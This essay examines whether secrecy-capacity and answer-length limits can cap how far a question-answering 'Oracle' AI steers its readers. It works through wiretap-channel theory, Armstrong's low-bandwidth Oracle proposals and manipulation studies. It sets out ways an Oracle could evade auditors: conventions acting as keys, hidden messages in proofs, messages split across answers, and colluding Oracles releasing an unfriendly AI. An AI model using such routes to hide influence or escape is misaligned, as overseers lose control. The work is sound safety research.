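# Secrecy capacity as a limit on how far a question-answering AI can steer its readers

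## Answers that steer, and the basic measures of information

An Oracle, in writing on AI safety, is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling such a system and concluded that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties.

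The main difficulty is that an AI confined to a box can still influence people through its answers, because they read the answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, find that this problem remains even if the box is perfect. In their model, the Oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output on the list would eventually lead people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. An Oracle that maximises reward therefore picks such an output. They deliberately assume the worst case, because a precaution that works against an arbitrarily clever Oracle should also work against a weaker one. They propose two remedies: an Oracle that answers as if nobody will read the answer, and an Oracle that can choose only from a short list.

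An Oracle can influence its readers without planning an escape or saying anything false. Armstrong and O'Rourke also simulated forecasts of company profits in a world where investors and customers react to the forecast. Under their rule, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the Oracle predicts. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6. If we extend their arithmetic, the only forecast that comes true for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best by announcing 10.5, and that accurate forecast would raise the company's profit by three quarters.

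An AI can also influence people without anyone intending it. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Burtell and Woodside, recalls the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason to expect more of this, because training a model on people's ratings of its output may reward it for manipulating them. It is harder to say how strong the effect is in practice, but it is not zero. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either read a set of information cards or talked for at least five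 exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side. The model was able to change both what people believed and what they did. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures roughly what a conversation adds to a slanted choice of facts. Because the model was following instructions, the result is better evidence of what it can do than of what it would do unprompted.

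### Steering and manipulation

Some of this influence is harmless, and some is the reason people ask questions. Steering here means how much the Oracle's choice of answer changes what a reader is likely to do, compared with default answers. The reader is the person who asks the question, reads the answer and acts on it. Default answers are the spread of answers a trusted source would give to the same question. Manipulative influence is the part of steering that the reader would reject if they learned how it came about.

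Suppose a reader asks what to cook with leeks. Most cookbooks would suggest a tart or a soup, but the Oracle suggests a gratin, and the reader makes one. The Oracle has steered the reader, who wouldn't mind learning exactly how it came to prefer gratin. Now suppose the reader asks which of two laptops to buy, and the Oracle adds, truthfully, that only three of the more expensive model remain in stock. It adds this because people spend more when they feel hurried. The reader buys the more expensive laptop and would be annoyed to learn why the Oracle mentioned the stock.

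It is not always clear whether a choice of wording is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. The two figures are equivalent, and a surgeon has to use one of them, or at least put one first. Some defenders of such "nudges" infer that deliberately choosing the more encouraging wording cannot be manipulation. In the entry's counterexample, a man on a packed subway car can't help bumping into people, but that hardly excuses him for timing a bump to push a rival for the same job out through the closing doors.

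Like the surgeon, an Oracle has to choose a wording for every sentence, so the baseline has to be a spread of answers and not one neutral answer. A trusted source would sometimes say "survive" and sometimes say "die". An Oracle that always picks whichever word wins consent departs from that spread, and an observer can in principle measure the departure without determining what the Oracle intended. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss a similar baseline, the "natural shifts" that people would undergo without the system. They point out that comparing people with their earlier selves would not work, because people change anyway and many of the changes are good, as when reading the news changes someone's beliefs.

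Philosophers have not agreed on what makes influence manipulative. The encyclopedia sorts the main accounts into influence that bypasses reason, influence that works by trickery, and influence that works by pressure, and each account has trouble with some cases. Nagging and guilt trips are ordinarily called manipulative, yet everyone notices them, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. The trickery account covers Iago but not peer pressure. Some philosophers have given up on a definition. AI researchers are divided in similar ways. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes covertness essential, defining AI manipulation as steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see, whereas Akbulut and colleagues emphasize bypassing a person's capacity to reason. Carroll and colleagues lay out four ingredients (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and report no consensus on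 which of them a definition needs.

The test of whether the reader would reject the influence on learning more is closest to the covert accounts, and like them it misses open pressure. Someone who gives in to open nagging already knows how it happened. This gap matters little here, because a theory of secrecy applies only to influence that depends on something staying hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a worse problem. It describes a hypothetical system that changes its users' views of what counts as manipulation, so readers under its influence might approve of everything done to them. One fix is to ask what the reader would have said before the conversation began, though this can't be checked afterward.

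### Bits, channels and capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, offers a way to put numbers on some of this. Let X be something uncertain, such as an answer the reader has not yet seen, and let p(x) be the probability of each value x that it might take. The entropy of X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

An outcome with probability one half carries one bit of information, an outcome with probability one quarter carries two, and entropy is the average number of bits over all the outcomes. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates this with coloured marbles drawn from an urn. With four equally likely colours, the entropy is 2 bits. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it falls to 1.75 bits because the draw is easier to guess. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a bit from a bus timetable counts the same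 as a bit from a blackmail letter. This is convenient for engineers but a concern for anyone who wants to bound persuasion.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen Y. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it comes out the same in both directions.

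A channel is a rule that gives, for every input x, the probability p(y|x) of each output y. The sender controls how often each input occurs; the channel fixes everything else. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all p(x).

Shannon's coding theorem shows that the capacity C, in bits per use, is the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages reliably. At any rate below C, some code makes errors as rare as one likes if the channel is used enough times, but no code can do so at rates above C.

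A reader who mishears a yes/no answer 10% of the time, whichever answer it was, receives it through a binary symmetric channel. The binary entropy function, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Mutual information also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty in what the reader hears minus the part that comes from mishearing. Mishearing contributes h(0.1) = 0.469 bits however often the Oracle says yes. H(Y) is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the Oracle says yes and no equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits per answer, in line with the general formula in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011). An Oracle that said yes nine times out of ten would convey only about 0.211 bits per answer across the same channel.

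Errors in a tenth of the answers remove nearly half the capacity, because the reader cannot tell which ones are wrong. A good code could still deliver about 531 bits over a thousand answers almost without error. The capacity figure is much less informative for a single answer, which involves no long code. A reader who asks once whether to have an operation, and has a 90% chance of receiving the reply correctly, may well act on it.

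### What processing cannot add

Several of the arguments about Oracles lean on one theorem, the data-processing inequality. Suppose X influences Y, Y influences Z, and X has no other route to Z. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Nothing done to Y can create information about X that Y lacked. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves it by adding up in two ways what Y and Z jointly reveal about X:

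I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information about X that Z adds for someone who already has Y. It is zero in a chain of this kind because Z depends on X only through Y. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

No published theorem seems to apply secrecy results of this kind to persuasion by an AI, so the translation here is a proposal. Let X be a goal that the Oracle pursues, Y its answer and Z the reader's action. If the goal can affect the action only through the answer, then the action reveals no more about the goal than the answer does, and if the answer is k bits long, the action and the goal share at most k bits of information. This limits how finely the Oracle can match the reader's behaviour to its goal, but not how much is at stake in that behaviour, since a single bit can determine whether the reader has an operation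 or refuses it.

There is another gap. Mutual information registers only what varies. An Oracle that recommends the same brand of phone to every reader on every occasion has a goal with zero entropy, so its answers carry zero bits about that goal, and it may sell a great many phones. To catch this kind of steering one has to compare the Oracle's answers with the default answers, which takes a measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q. Two such measures recur. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

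D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

is the average evidence, in bits per observation, that samples from P give against the hypothesis that they came from Q. It is not a true distance, as *Quantum information and computation* notes, because swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Mutual information is a special case: it is the divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from what that distribution would be if the two were independent. Total variation distance,

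TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

is the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any event.

If a trusted source would answer a certain question yes half the time and the Oracle says yes 70% of the time, the total variation distance between their answers is 0.2. The divergence of the Oracle's answers from the default is 0.119 bits, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.126 bits. Total variation is easier to interpret. If a reader would respond to any given answer the same way whoever gave it, the Oracle changes the probability of any action by that reader by at most 20 percentage points. Both measures also obey a data-processing inequality. For the reader who mishears a tenth of the answers, the total variation distance shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16, and the divergence from the default shrinks from 0.119 to 0.075 bits.

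### The question and the main views

Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* describes the Oracle problem in cryptographic terms, in which Alice wants answers to her questions without the Oracle passing key information to an eavesdropper, Eve. In information theory, secrecy capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can tell one listener a message while another learns almost nothing about it. It might limit how far an Oracle can steer its readers if the eavesdropper is an auditor, a trusted party who inspects the answers for signs of manipulation. The argument is that an auditor who hears nearly everything the reader hears leaves the Oracle little room for hidden influence. Some think a simpler remedy is enough, because a sufficiently short answer leaves no room for a scheme. Others would rather restrict what the Oracle knows about its reader, because tailored manipulation needs facts about its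 target. Sceptics reply that counting bits does not bound persuasion at all, since a very short word at the right moment may be enough. Another option is to set secrecy aside and measure directly how far behaviour moves from the baseline. Much of the disagreement is about which listener hears less, which measure of leakage (how much an observation reveals about something meant to stay hidden) can support a guarantee, and how few bits it takes to move a person.

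## What the wiretap theorems prove

Claude Shannon's 1949 theory of secrecy dealt with a sender and a receiver who share a key. One of its main results, as summarised in *Information Theoretic Security* (Liang, Poor and Shamai, 2008), is that an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted text learns nothing about the message only if there are at least as many keys as messages. In *The Wire-Tap Channel* (1975), Aaron Wyner gave the sender no key and asked how much could stay secret if the eavesdropper hears a noisier signal than the receiver.

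### Wyner's model

The sender picks a message W from M equally likely possibilities and turns it into a codeword Xⁿ, a sequence of n channel inputs. The receiver hears a noisy version, Yⁿ, and the eavesdropper hears another, Zⁿ. The rate of the code is R = (log₂ M)/n bits per use. The sender wants two things as n grows:

- Reliability: the probability that the receiver decodes the wrong message goes to zero.
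- Secrecy: I(W;Zⁿ)/n, the information per use that Zⁿ reveals about the message, goes to zero.

The secrecy capacity, C_S, is the highest rate at which codes can let the intended receiver decode a message reliably while keeping it secret from an eavesdropper. The definition of secrecy used here is the weakest in common use, but the stricter ones lead to the same capacity, according to TU Berlin's textbook chapter *The Wiretap Channel*.

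*The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel* (Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman, 1978) assumes that the eavesdropper knows how the sender encodes and how the receiver decodes, so only the extra noise in the eavesdropper's channel protects the message. Liang and colleagues point out that this protection holds even if the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power.

Wyner began with a receiver who hears perfectly. Suppose that the eavesdropper mishears each bit with probability 0.2, and that the sender wants to send a single yes or no. The sender can choose ten random bits with an odd number of ones for yes and an even number for no. The receiver counts the ones to get the answer. The eavesdropper will typically mishear a couple of the bits, and each error switches the count between odd and even. As a result, the eavesdropper's best guess is right only 50.3% of the time.

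This code is inefficient because it takes ten channel uses to send one bit, whereas Wyner's theorem allows h(0.2) = 0.722 secret bits per use. It is also fragile, because a receiver who misheard 5% of the bits would get the answer right only 67% of the time. A better code has to correct the receiver's errors without correcting the eavesdropper's.

### Random binning

The standard solution is random binning, in which many codewords carry the same message. Let the receiver mishear 5% of the bits and the eavesdropper 20%, and let the sender use the channel 1,000 times. If zeros and ones are equally common, the receiver can learn up to 1,000 × (1 − h(0.05)) = 714 bits about the codeword, and the eavesdropper up to 1,000 × (1 − h(0.2)) = 278 bits. Ignoring the small safety margins that a real code needs, the construction works as follows:

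1. The sender draws up a list of 2⁷¹⁴ random codewords, each 1,000 bits long. This is about as many as the receiver can reliably tell apart.
2. The sender sorts them into 2⁴³⁶ bins of 2²⁷⁸ codewords each, and assigns one message to each bin. The receiver and the eavesdropper both get a copy of the sorted list.
3. To send a message, the sender picks a codeword at random from its bin and transmits it.
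4. The receiver works out which codeword best fits the signal, and looks up its bin.

The receiver therefore learns 714 bits, of which 436 are the message and 278 are the sender's random choice. To see why the eavesdropper learns almost nothing about the message, note that the codeword determines the message, so that

I(W;Zⁿ) = I(Xⁿ;Zⁿ) − I(Xⁿ;Zⁿ|W).

The first term on the right is what the eavesdropper learns about the codeword, which is at most 278 bits. The second is what they would learn about the codeword if they were told the bin. Only 2²⁷⁸ candidates would then remain, just few enough for the eavesdropper to pick out the right one, so the second term is also about 278 bits. The difference is close to zero because the random choice uses up the capacity of the eavesdropper's channel, leaving almost none for the message. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman make the same point by contradiction.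 An eavesdropper who could work out the message could then identify the codeword, and would have received 714 bits through a channel that carries only 278.

Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman show that the sender can use other messages in place of random filler. If the secrecy capacity is half the receiver's capacity, the sender can transmit two messages at once, each hidden when taken alone. But an eavesdropper who discovers one of them by other means can then work out the other.

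A sender could also drop the filler and use all 714 bits for one long message. The eavesdropper would then learn up to 278 bits of it and remain uncertain about 436, or 61%. For symmetric channels like these, Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman report that the rate multiplied by the fraction of the message that stays uncertain cannot exceed the secrecy capacity. So a sender who raises the rate does not hide any more bits, because the eavesdropper can learn the extra ones.

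### The formula for degraded channels

Wyner solved the problem for degraded channels, where adding noise to the receiver's signal would reproduce the eavesdropper's. The example above is of this kind, because flipping one in six of the bits the receiver hears would produce an error rate of exactly 20%. For such channels,

C_S = max [I(X;Y) − I(X;Z)], taken over all p(x).

With error rates of 0.05 and 0.2, equally likely inputs are best, and the formula gives

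C_S = (1 − h(0.05)) − (1 − h(0.2)) = h(0.2) − h(0.05) = 0.722 − 0.286 = 0.436 bits per use.

If the receiver heard perfectly, this would rise to 0.722. If the two listeners had the same error rate, it would fall to zero.

In this example the secrecy capacity is the receiver's capacity minus the eavesdropper's. This is not always true, because the input frequencies that suit one listener may not suit the other. *On a special class of broadcast channels with confidential messages* (1997) shows that the subtraction gives the secrecy capacity for symmetric channels if the receiver's channel is "less noisy" than the eavesdropper's, a technical term defined below.

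The subtraction also works for the Gaussian channel, a standard model of radio in which random noise adds to a signal of limited power. If the signal has power P and the noise has power N₁ at the receiver and N₂ at the eavesdropper, the secrecy capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N₁) − ½ log₂(1 + P/N₂). More signal power helps both the receiver and the eavesdropper, so the difference levels off. If the noise is twice as strong at the eavesdropper as at the receiver, the secrecy capacity never exceeds half a bit per channel use.

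Binning shows that some code reaches the secrecy capacity, which makes it an achievability result. The matching converse, that no code can do better, takes only a few lines. Consider any code at all that the receiver can decode reliably, and ask how uncertain the eavesdropper can be about the message:

H(W|Zⁿ) ≤ I(W;Yⁿ|Zⁿ) + small ≤ I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ|Zⁿ) + small ≤ n × max I(X;Y|Z) + small.

The first step holds because Yⁿ is enough to decode the message, so anyone who also saw Yⁿ would have hardly any uncertainty left. The second step follows from the data-processing inequality, because the message affects the signals only through the codeword. The third holds because the noise is independent across uses of the channel. For a degraded channel, I(X;Y|Z) equals I(X;Y) − I(X;Z), so the eavesdropper's uncertainty is at most nC_S bits, plus an allowance for the receiver's rare errors. The argument assumes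 nothing about how the sender designed the code.

### The general formula

Imre Csiszár and János Körner extended the theory in 1978 to channels where neither listener hears a degraded version of what the other hears. Their formula, as Ozel and Ulukus (2011), in *Wiretap Channels*, state it, is

C_S = max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Z)], taken over all p(v) and p(x|v),

where V is an auxiliary variable that can affect Y and Z only through X. In practice, V is what the sender would like to transmit, and the sender passes it through an artificial noisy channel to produce the actual input X. It is strange that adding noise to one's own signal could help. But the noise may hurt the eavesdropper more than the receiver.

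This can happen when the two listeners have different kinds of noise. Suppose the receiver mishears 10% of the bits without knowing which, while the eavesdropper loses a fraction e of the bits but knows which ones are missing and hears the rest perfectly. The eavesdropper has what is called an erasure channel, whose capacity is 1 − e. At e = 0.4, the eavesdropper can learn 0.6 bits per use and the receiver only 0.531, so the eavesdropper seems to have the better channel. Now suppose the sender flips 20% of the bits at random before transmitting them. The receiver's total error rate rises from 10% to 26%, leaving 1 − h(0.26) = 0.173 bits per use. The eavesdropper still receives 60% of the bits, but each now has a 20% chance of being wrong, leaving 0.6 × (1 − h(0.2)) = 0.167. The receiver now learns 0.006 bits per use more than the eavesdropper, which is enough for about six secret bits in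 a thousand uses, compared with none without the added noise.

Deliberate noise can also help when the receiver already has the advantage. At e = 0.5, the sender can achieve at most 0.531 − 0.5 = 0.031 secret bits per use without it. Flipping 5% of the bits before sending them raises this to 0.059, so subtracting one capacity from the other would underestimate the secrecy capacity by nearly half. (The figures in both examples are calculated here from the formula.)

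### Three ways to hear better

These examples show that "the eavesdropper hears better" can mean several things. Information theorists distinguish three relations, which Nair (2009), in *Capacity regions of two new classes of 2-receiver broadcast channels*, defines in essentially this way:

- B's channel is a degraded version of A's if adding noise to A's signal would reproduce B's.
- A's channel is less noisy than B's if I(V;A) ≥ I(V;B) for every V that reaches the listeners only through X.
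- A's channel is more capable than B's if I(X;A) ≥ I(X;B) for every choice of input frequencies.

If B's channel is a degraded version of A's, then A's is less noisy, by the data-processing inequality. If A's is less noisy, it is also more capable, because V may be X itself. Neither implication works in reverse. Nair compares a channel that erases half the bits with one that flips 11.01% of them. The erasure channel is slightly more capable, with a capacity of 0.5 against 0.4998. But it is not less noisy, because if the sender first flips 5% of the bits, the listener with erasures learns 0.357 bits per use about the original and the listener with flips learns 0.392.

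In the general formula, the secrecy capacity is zero exactly when the eavesdropper's channel is less noisy than the receiver's. If the eavesdropper's channel is only more capable than the receiver's, the secrecy capacity can still be positive. Ozel and Ulukus also note that if the receiver's channel is more capable than the eavesdropper's, V = X is optimal, so the sender doesn't need to add deliberate noise.

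For a receiver with 10% flips and an eavesdropper with erasures, the thresholds listed in *Alignment of Polarized Sets* (2014) fall at erasure rates of 0.2, 0.36 and 0.469:

| Eavesdropper's erasure rate | How the channels compare | Can the sender keep a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The receiver's channel is a degraded version of the eavesdropper's | No |
| 0.2 to 0.36 | The eavesdropper's is less noisy, but the receiver's is not a degraded version of it | Only from an eavesdropper with limited computing power |
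| 0.36 to 0.469 | The eavesdropper's is more capable, but not less noisy | Yes, by adding noise |
| Above 0.469 | Neither is more capable | Yes, and added noise raises the rate |

The threshold is 0.2 because an eavesdropper who has lost 20% of the bits can decode whatever the receiver can. If the eavesdropper replaces each missing bit with a coin flip, half of the guesses will be wrong, which gives the receiver's error rate of 10%. An eavesdropper who has lost fewer bits can discard some and do the same.

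The threshold at 0.36 comes from the deliberate noise. When the sender makes V almost random, so that each bit is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the amount the receiver learns is proportional to (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, and the amount the eavesdropper learns is proportional, by the same factor, to 1 − e. The receiver therefore learns more than the eavesdropper only if e is above 0.36.

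An eavesdropper who loses between 20% and 36% of the bits can always learn something substantial about the message if they have unlimited computing power. Real eavesdroppers don't, and *Beyond the Csiszár-Korner Bound* (Ishai, Korb and colleagues, 2022) shows how a sender could take advantage of this. The sender transmits a random string of bits, along with a program that reveals the message only when given a copy of the string with about 10% of the bits wrong. The receiver's copy has about that many errors. An eavesdropper who loses 30% of the bits and guesses them will have about 15% wrong, so the program won't reveal the message to them. To stop the eavesdropper from reading the message in the program's code, the sender obfuscates the program, scrambling it so that people can run it but can't learn anything else from it.

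The scheme assumes that this type of obfuscation is secure. Ishai and colleagues conjecture that a known technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, is good enough. If they are right, the sender can use the scheme to deliver a short encryption key and then send ordinary encrypted messages at the receiver's full capacity. At an erasure rate of 0.3, that is 0.531 hidden bits per use, on a channel whose secrecy capacity is zero. The sender doesn't need to know how noisy the eavesdropper's channel is. Against an eavesdropper with ordinary computers, a secrecy capacity of zero would therefore guarantee that nothing can be hidden only when the receiver's channel is a degraded version of the eavesdropper's.

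### Short messages

Capacity is a limit as n goes to infinity, but real messages have finite length. Yang, Schaefer and Poor (2017), in *Wiretap Channels*, study the highest rate R*(n, ε, δ) that a sender can reach in n channel uses if the receiver errs with probability at most ε and the leakage is at most δ. They measure leakage by the total variation distance between the joint distribution of W and Zⁿ and the distribution they would have if W were uniform and independent of Zⁿ.

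For a receiver who hears perfectly and an eavesdropper who mishears each bit with probability p, they find that

R* ≈ h(p) − √(v/n) × Q⁻¹(δ/(1 − ε)), with v = p(1 − p) [log₂((1 − p)/p)]².

Here Q⁻¹(a) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability a. With p = 0.11, the secrecy capacity is 0.5 bits per use. If ε and δ are both one in a thousand and the code is 400 uses long, Yang and colleagues calculate that the best rate is between 0.34 and 0.36 bits per use. The sender can then hide about 140 bits, compared with 200 at capacity. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the code's length, so by the same formula a code of 10,000 uses would reach about 0.47 bits per use. For most other channels, the best known upper and lower bounds on the best rate do not meet.

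The penalty for short messages depends on how strict the requirements are. If δ/(1 − ε) is above one half, Q⁻¹ is negative and the achievable rate for a short message is higher than the secrecy capacity. Once ε + δ exceeds 1, secrecy no longer limits the rate, and the sender can use the receiver's full capacity.

Yang and colleagues explain how a sender can trade reliability for secrecy by sometimes transmitting the codeword for a random message instead of the real one. If the sender does this nine times in ten, the receiver is wrong about 90% of the time, but the leakage falls to at most 0.1, even if the eavesdropper receives every bit correctly. The eavesdropper still decodes everything the receiver does, and the leakage is small only because real messages are rare. A sender who is content with an occasional success can therefore satisfy a loose limit on leakage, so a useful limit has to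 be small compared with how often the sender hopes to succeed.

Upper bounds for short messages can be simple. Suppose the receiver's channel is a degraded version of the eavesdropper's. The eavesdropper can then simulate the receiver's signal and apply the receiver's decoding rule, so they get the message right with probability at least 1 − ε. If Zⁿ were independent of a uniformly random message, they would be right with probability 1/M. The leakage is therefore at least 1 − ε − 1/M. For a single yes or no that the receiver gets right 99% of the time, the leakage is at least 0.49, out of a possible 0.5. *Finite-Blocklength Bounds for Wiretap Channels* (Yang, Schaefer and Poor, 2016) proves a similar inequality for eavesdroppers who narrow the possibilities down to a list. These bounds hold for any number of channel uses, including one.

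Engineers already use such bounds to check designs. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) studies electronic devices wrapped in a foil whose manufacturing variations provide a secret key. An attacker who drills through the foil destroys some of these variations and tries to reconstruct the key from the rest. Maringer and Hiller show that in one practical scenario, the foil needs at least 459 measuring cells for 128-bit security. They also use their bound to show, without finding the flaw, that an existing design must either leak information about its key or be insecure in some other way.

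### Why only the converse binds a hostile sender

In Wyner's problem, the sender wants secrecy and chooses the code. The achievability theorem helps the sender by guaranteeing that a suitable code exists. The converse shows that no code can beat a certain limit, so engineers know when to stop looking for a better one. The proposed ceiling on an Oracle's hidden influence treats the Oracle as the sender and the auditor as the eavesdropper, which makes secrecy a danger.

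The achievability theorem describes what a hostile Oracle might be able to do, but does not restrict it, because nobody can make the Oracle use textbook codes or leave the safety margins an honest engineer would. Only the converse can restrict the Oracle, because it covers every possible code, including those nobody has thought of. It implies that the reader can decode at most about nC_S bits while the auditor remains uncertain, but it doesn't limit how much the Oracle tells the reader.

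The assumption of long blocks matters less when the sender is hostile. Random binning needs long blocks, but upper bounds like those of Yang and colleagues apply at any block length.

Knowing the channel statistics matters just as much. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman warn that a sender who misjudges the noise may lose all secrecy, because the eavesdropper may hear better than expected. Someone relying on a ceiling has the opposite worry, that the auditor hears worse than expected. If the reader's error rate is 0.05 and we believe the auditor's is 0.1, we calculate a ceiling of h(0.1) − h(0.05) = 0.183 bits per use. If the auditor's error rate is really 0.2, the true ceiling is 0.436, more than twice as high.

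The model also assumes that the eavesdropper knows the code. This is cautious for an honest sender, who should prepare for a well-informed enemy, but optimistic for an auditor, because a hostile Oracle is unlikely to explain its code. An auditor may see every word of an answer and still miss a message that depends on a convention known only to the Oracle and the reader.

Such a convention acts as a key, and Wyner's converse applies only if there is no key. Liang and colleagues note that a shared key relaxes the conditions for secrecy, and that two parties who begin with correlated observations can agree on a key in a conversation the eavesdropper hears. The converse also assumes that messages travel in one direction. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman report that when the receiver can reply, the sender can communicate reliably and secretly even if the eavesdropper has the better channel. A limit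 based on Wyner's formula might therefore hold for a single answer to a stranger but fail for a long conversation with someone the Oracle knows well.

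## The case for limiting the length of the answer

Wyner's formula requires knowing what each listener hears. A simpler approach is to limit how much the Oracle can say to anyone. If manipulating a reader takes a message of at least a certain length, an Oracle limited to shorter answers can't do it, whatever code it uses.

### Armstrong's key

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong turned this idea into a puzzle. Alice asks an Oracle questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. The Oracle is trying to pass Eve a key, K, which is |K| bits long. Alice wants useful answers, but she must keep Eve from getting the key, whose length she doesn't know.

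The key stands for whatever an answer would have to contain in order to manipulate someone. This makes it possible to ask how much information manipulation takes without a theory of how persuasion works. Eve doesn't have to be a second person. She can be Alice a few minutes later, once the answer has persuaded her, which is why Alice cannot hide the answer from her. The correspondences are as follows (the last column is added here):

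| In the puzzle | With a real Oracle | In information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The reader who asks the question | A listener who receives Y |
| Eve | The same reader after persuasion, or anyone else who sees the answer | A listener who receives Z, identical to Y |
| The key | The content that would manipulate the reader | The message the Oracle wants to send |
| The length of the key | The least information that manipulation takes | The length of that message in bits |
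| A short list of allowed answers | A limit on what the Oracle can say | A limit on the channel's capacity |

An auditor listens on the reader's behalf, so the reader is safer if the auditor hears well, whereas Eve is the person the Oracle is trying to reach. Secrecy capacity doesn't help Alice here because she and Eve receive the same signal. I(V;Y) therefore equals I(V;Z) whatever the sender does, so the secrecy capacity is zero and Alice can't learn anything that Eve doesn't.

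Armstrong proposes limiting ordinary capacity instead. Alice writes a list of N allowed answers and the Oracle picks one, so an answer carries at most log₂ N bits. N has to be far smaller than 2^|K|, the number of possible keys. Eve can settle on only one guess for each possible answer, so she can guess at most N of the 2^|K| keys correctly. If every key is equally likely as far as she knows, her chance of finding the right one is therefore at most N/2^|K|. With a 30-bit key and 1,000 allowed answers, that limit is about one in a million.

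This bound covers every possible code, as the converse in Wyner's problem does, and it also holds for a single answer. It doesn't require an auditor or an estimate of anyone's error rate. But each extra bit in the answer doubles Eve's chance, and if she already knows or can guess part of the key, only the length of the remaining part counts.

### Short lists in practice

Armstrong calls this kind of Oracle "low-bandwidth". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists similar earlier proposals to restrict an Oracle to yes-or-no answers, and to reset it after each question so that it can't influence its users over a long period.

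A short answer can still be useful. In *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an Oracle, Armstrong imagines choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The Oracle names one project, we pick another at random, and a year later we reward the Oracle if we judge that its project has done better. Naming one of a million projects takes 20 bits, less than three characters of plain text.

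*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* goes further and proposes releasing only a single bit of information. The AI has to prove a theorem, and only a checking program receives the proof. The program reports whether the proof is correct and then discards it. The same method works for any yes/no question in NP, the class of questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence.

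Giammona, an entrant in Armstrong's contest, also suggested asking for a proof that a computer can check, but for people to use as an answer. This channel is much wider because a theorem usually has many correct proofs, which differ in the order of the steps and the names of the variables. An Oracle could therefore hide a message in a proof that passes every check.

When Armstrong revised the work with O'Rorke, they dropped Alice, Eve and the key. In the later version, some outputs lead people to release the Oracle, and the designer tries to write a list that contains none of them. The list is still short, and the Oracle still cares only about its reward for the current question, or "episode". This model is closer to how people would use a real Oracle, but without a key length to compare with N, the designer has to judge how short the list must be.

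### Many short answers

Several short answers can together carry more information than the limit on any one of them allows. Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrate this with a treasure behind one of a hundred doors. Suppose we think it is safe to let an Oracle choose from up to 20 possible answers. We could divide the doors into ten groups of ten, ask one Oracle which group contains the treasure, and ask another which door to open in that group. Each Oracle has only ten possible answers, but together they have 100 combinations, five times the limit. If we can't check the first answer until we have the second, each Oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message.

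Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore require us to check and reward each answer before asking for the next, which removes the Oracle's freedom to choose what it says. If the treasure is in the fourth group, and we can confirm that without opening all the doors, only "four" earns a reward, so the answer tells us about the treasure and nothing else. More generally, if A different answers would pass the check, the Oracle can add at most log₂ A bits of its own. That leaves no room for steering when only one answer is correct, however long it is, and about ten bits when a thousand answers are acceptable.

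Without such checks, twenty yes/no answers can convey any one of about a million messages. Resetting the Oracle after each question may not prevent this, because the reader still remembers the earlier answers, and a capable Oracle might work out what its previous copies would have said.

Armstrong concedes that cooperation between Oracles is a serious problem. According to *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, many low-bandwidth Oracles could jointly transmit the design of an unfriendly AI, which would take over and give all of them the maximum reward. They could do this without communicating if each reasoned that similar Oracles in the same position would make the same choice. Whether they would do so depends on how they make decisions, what earns them rewards, and what precautions people take. In a follow-up, Armstrong found that Oracles don't need this reasoning if they answer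 in turn and can see the earlier answers. The first can begin a message knowing that the others will find it worthwhile to finish it, provided the reward arrives before the first one's episode ends.

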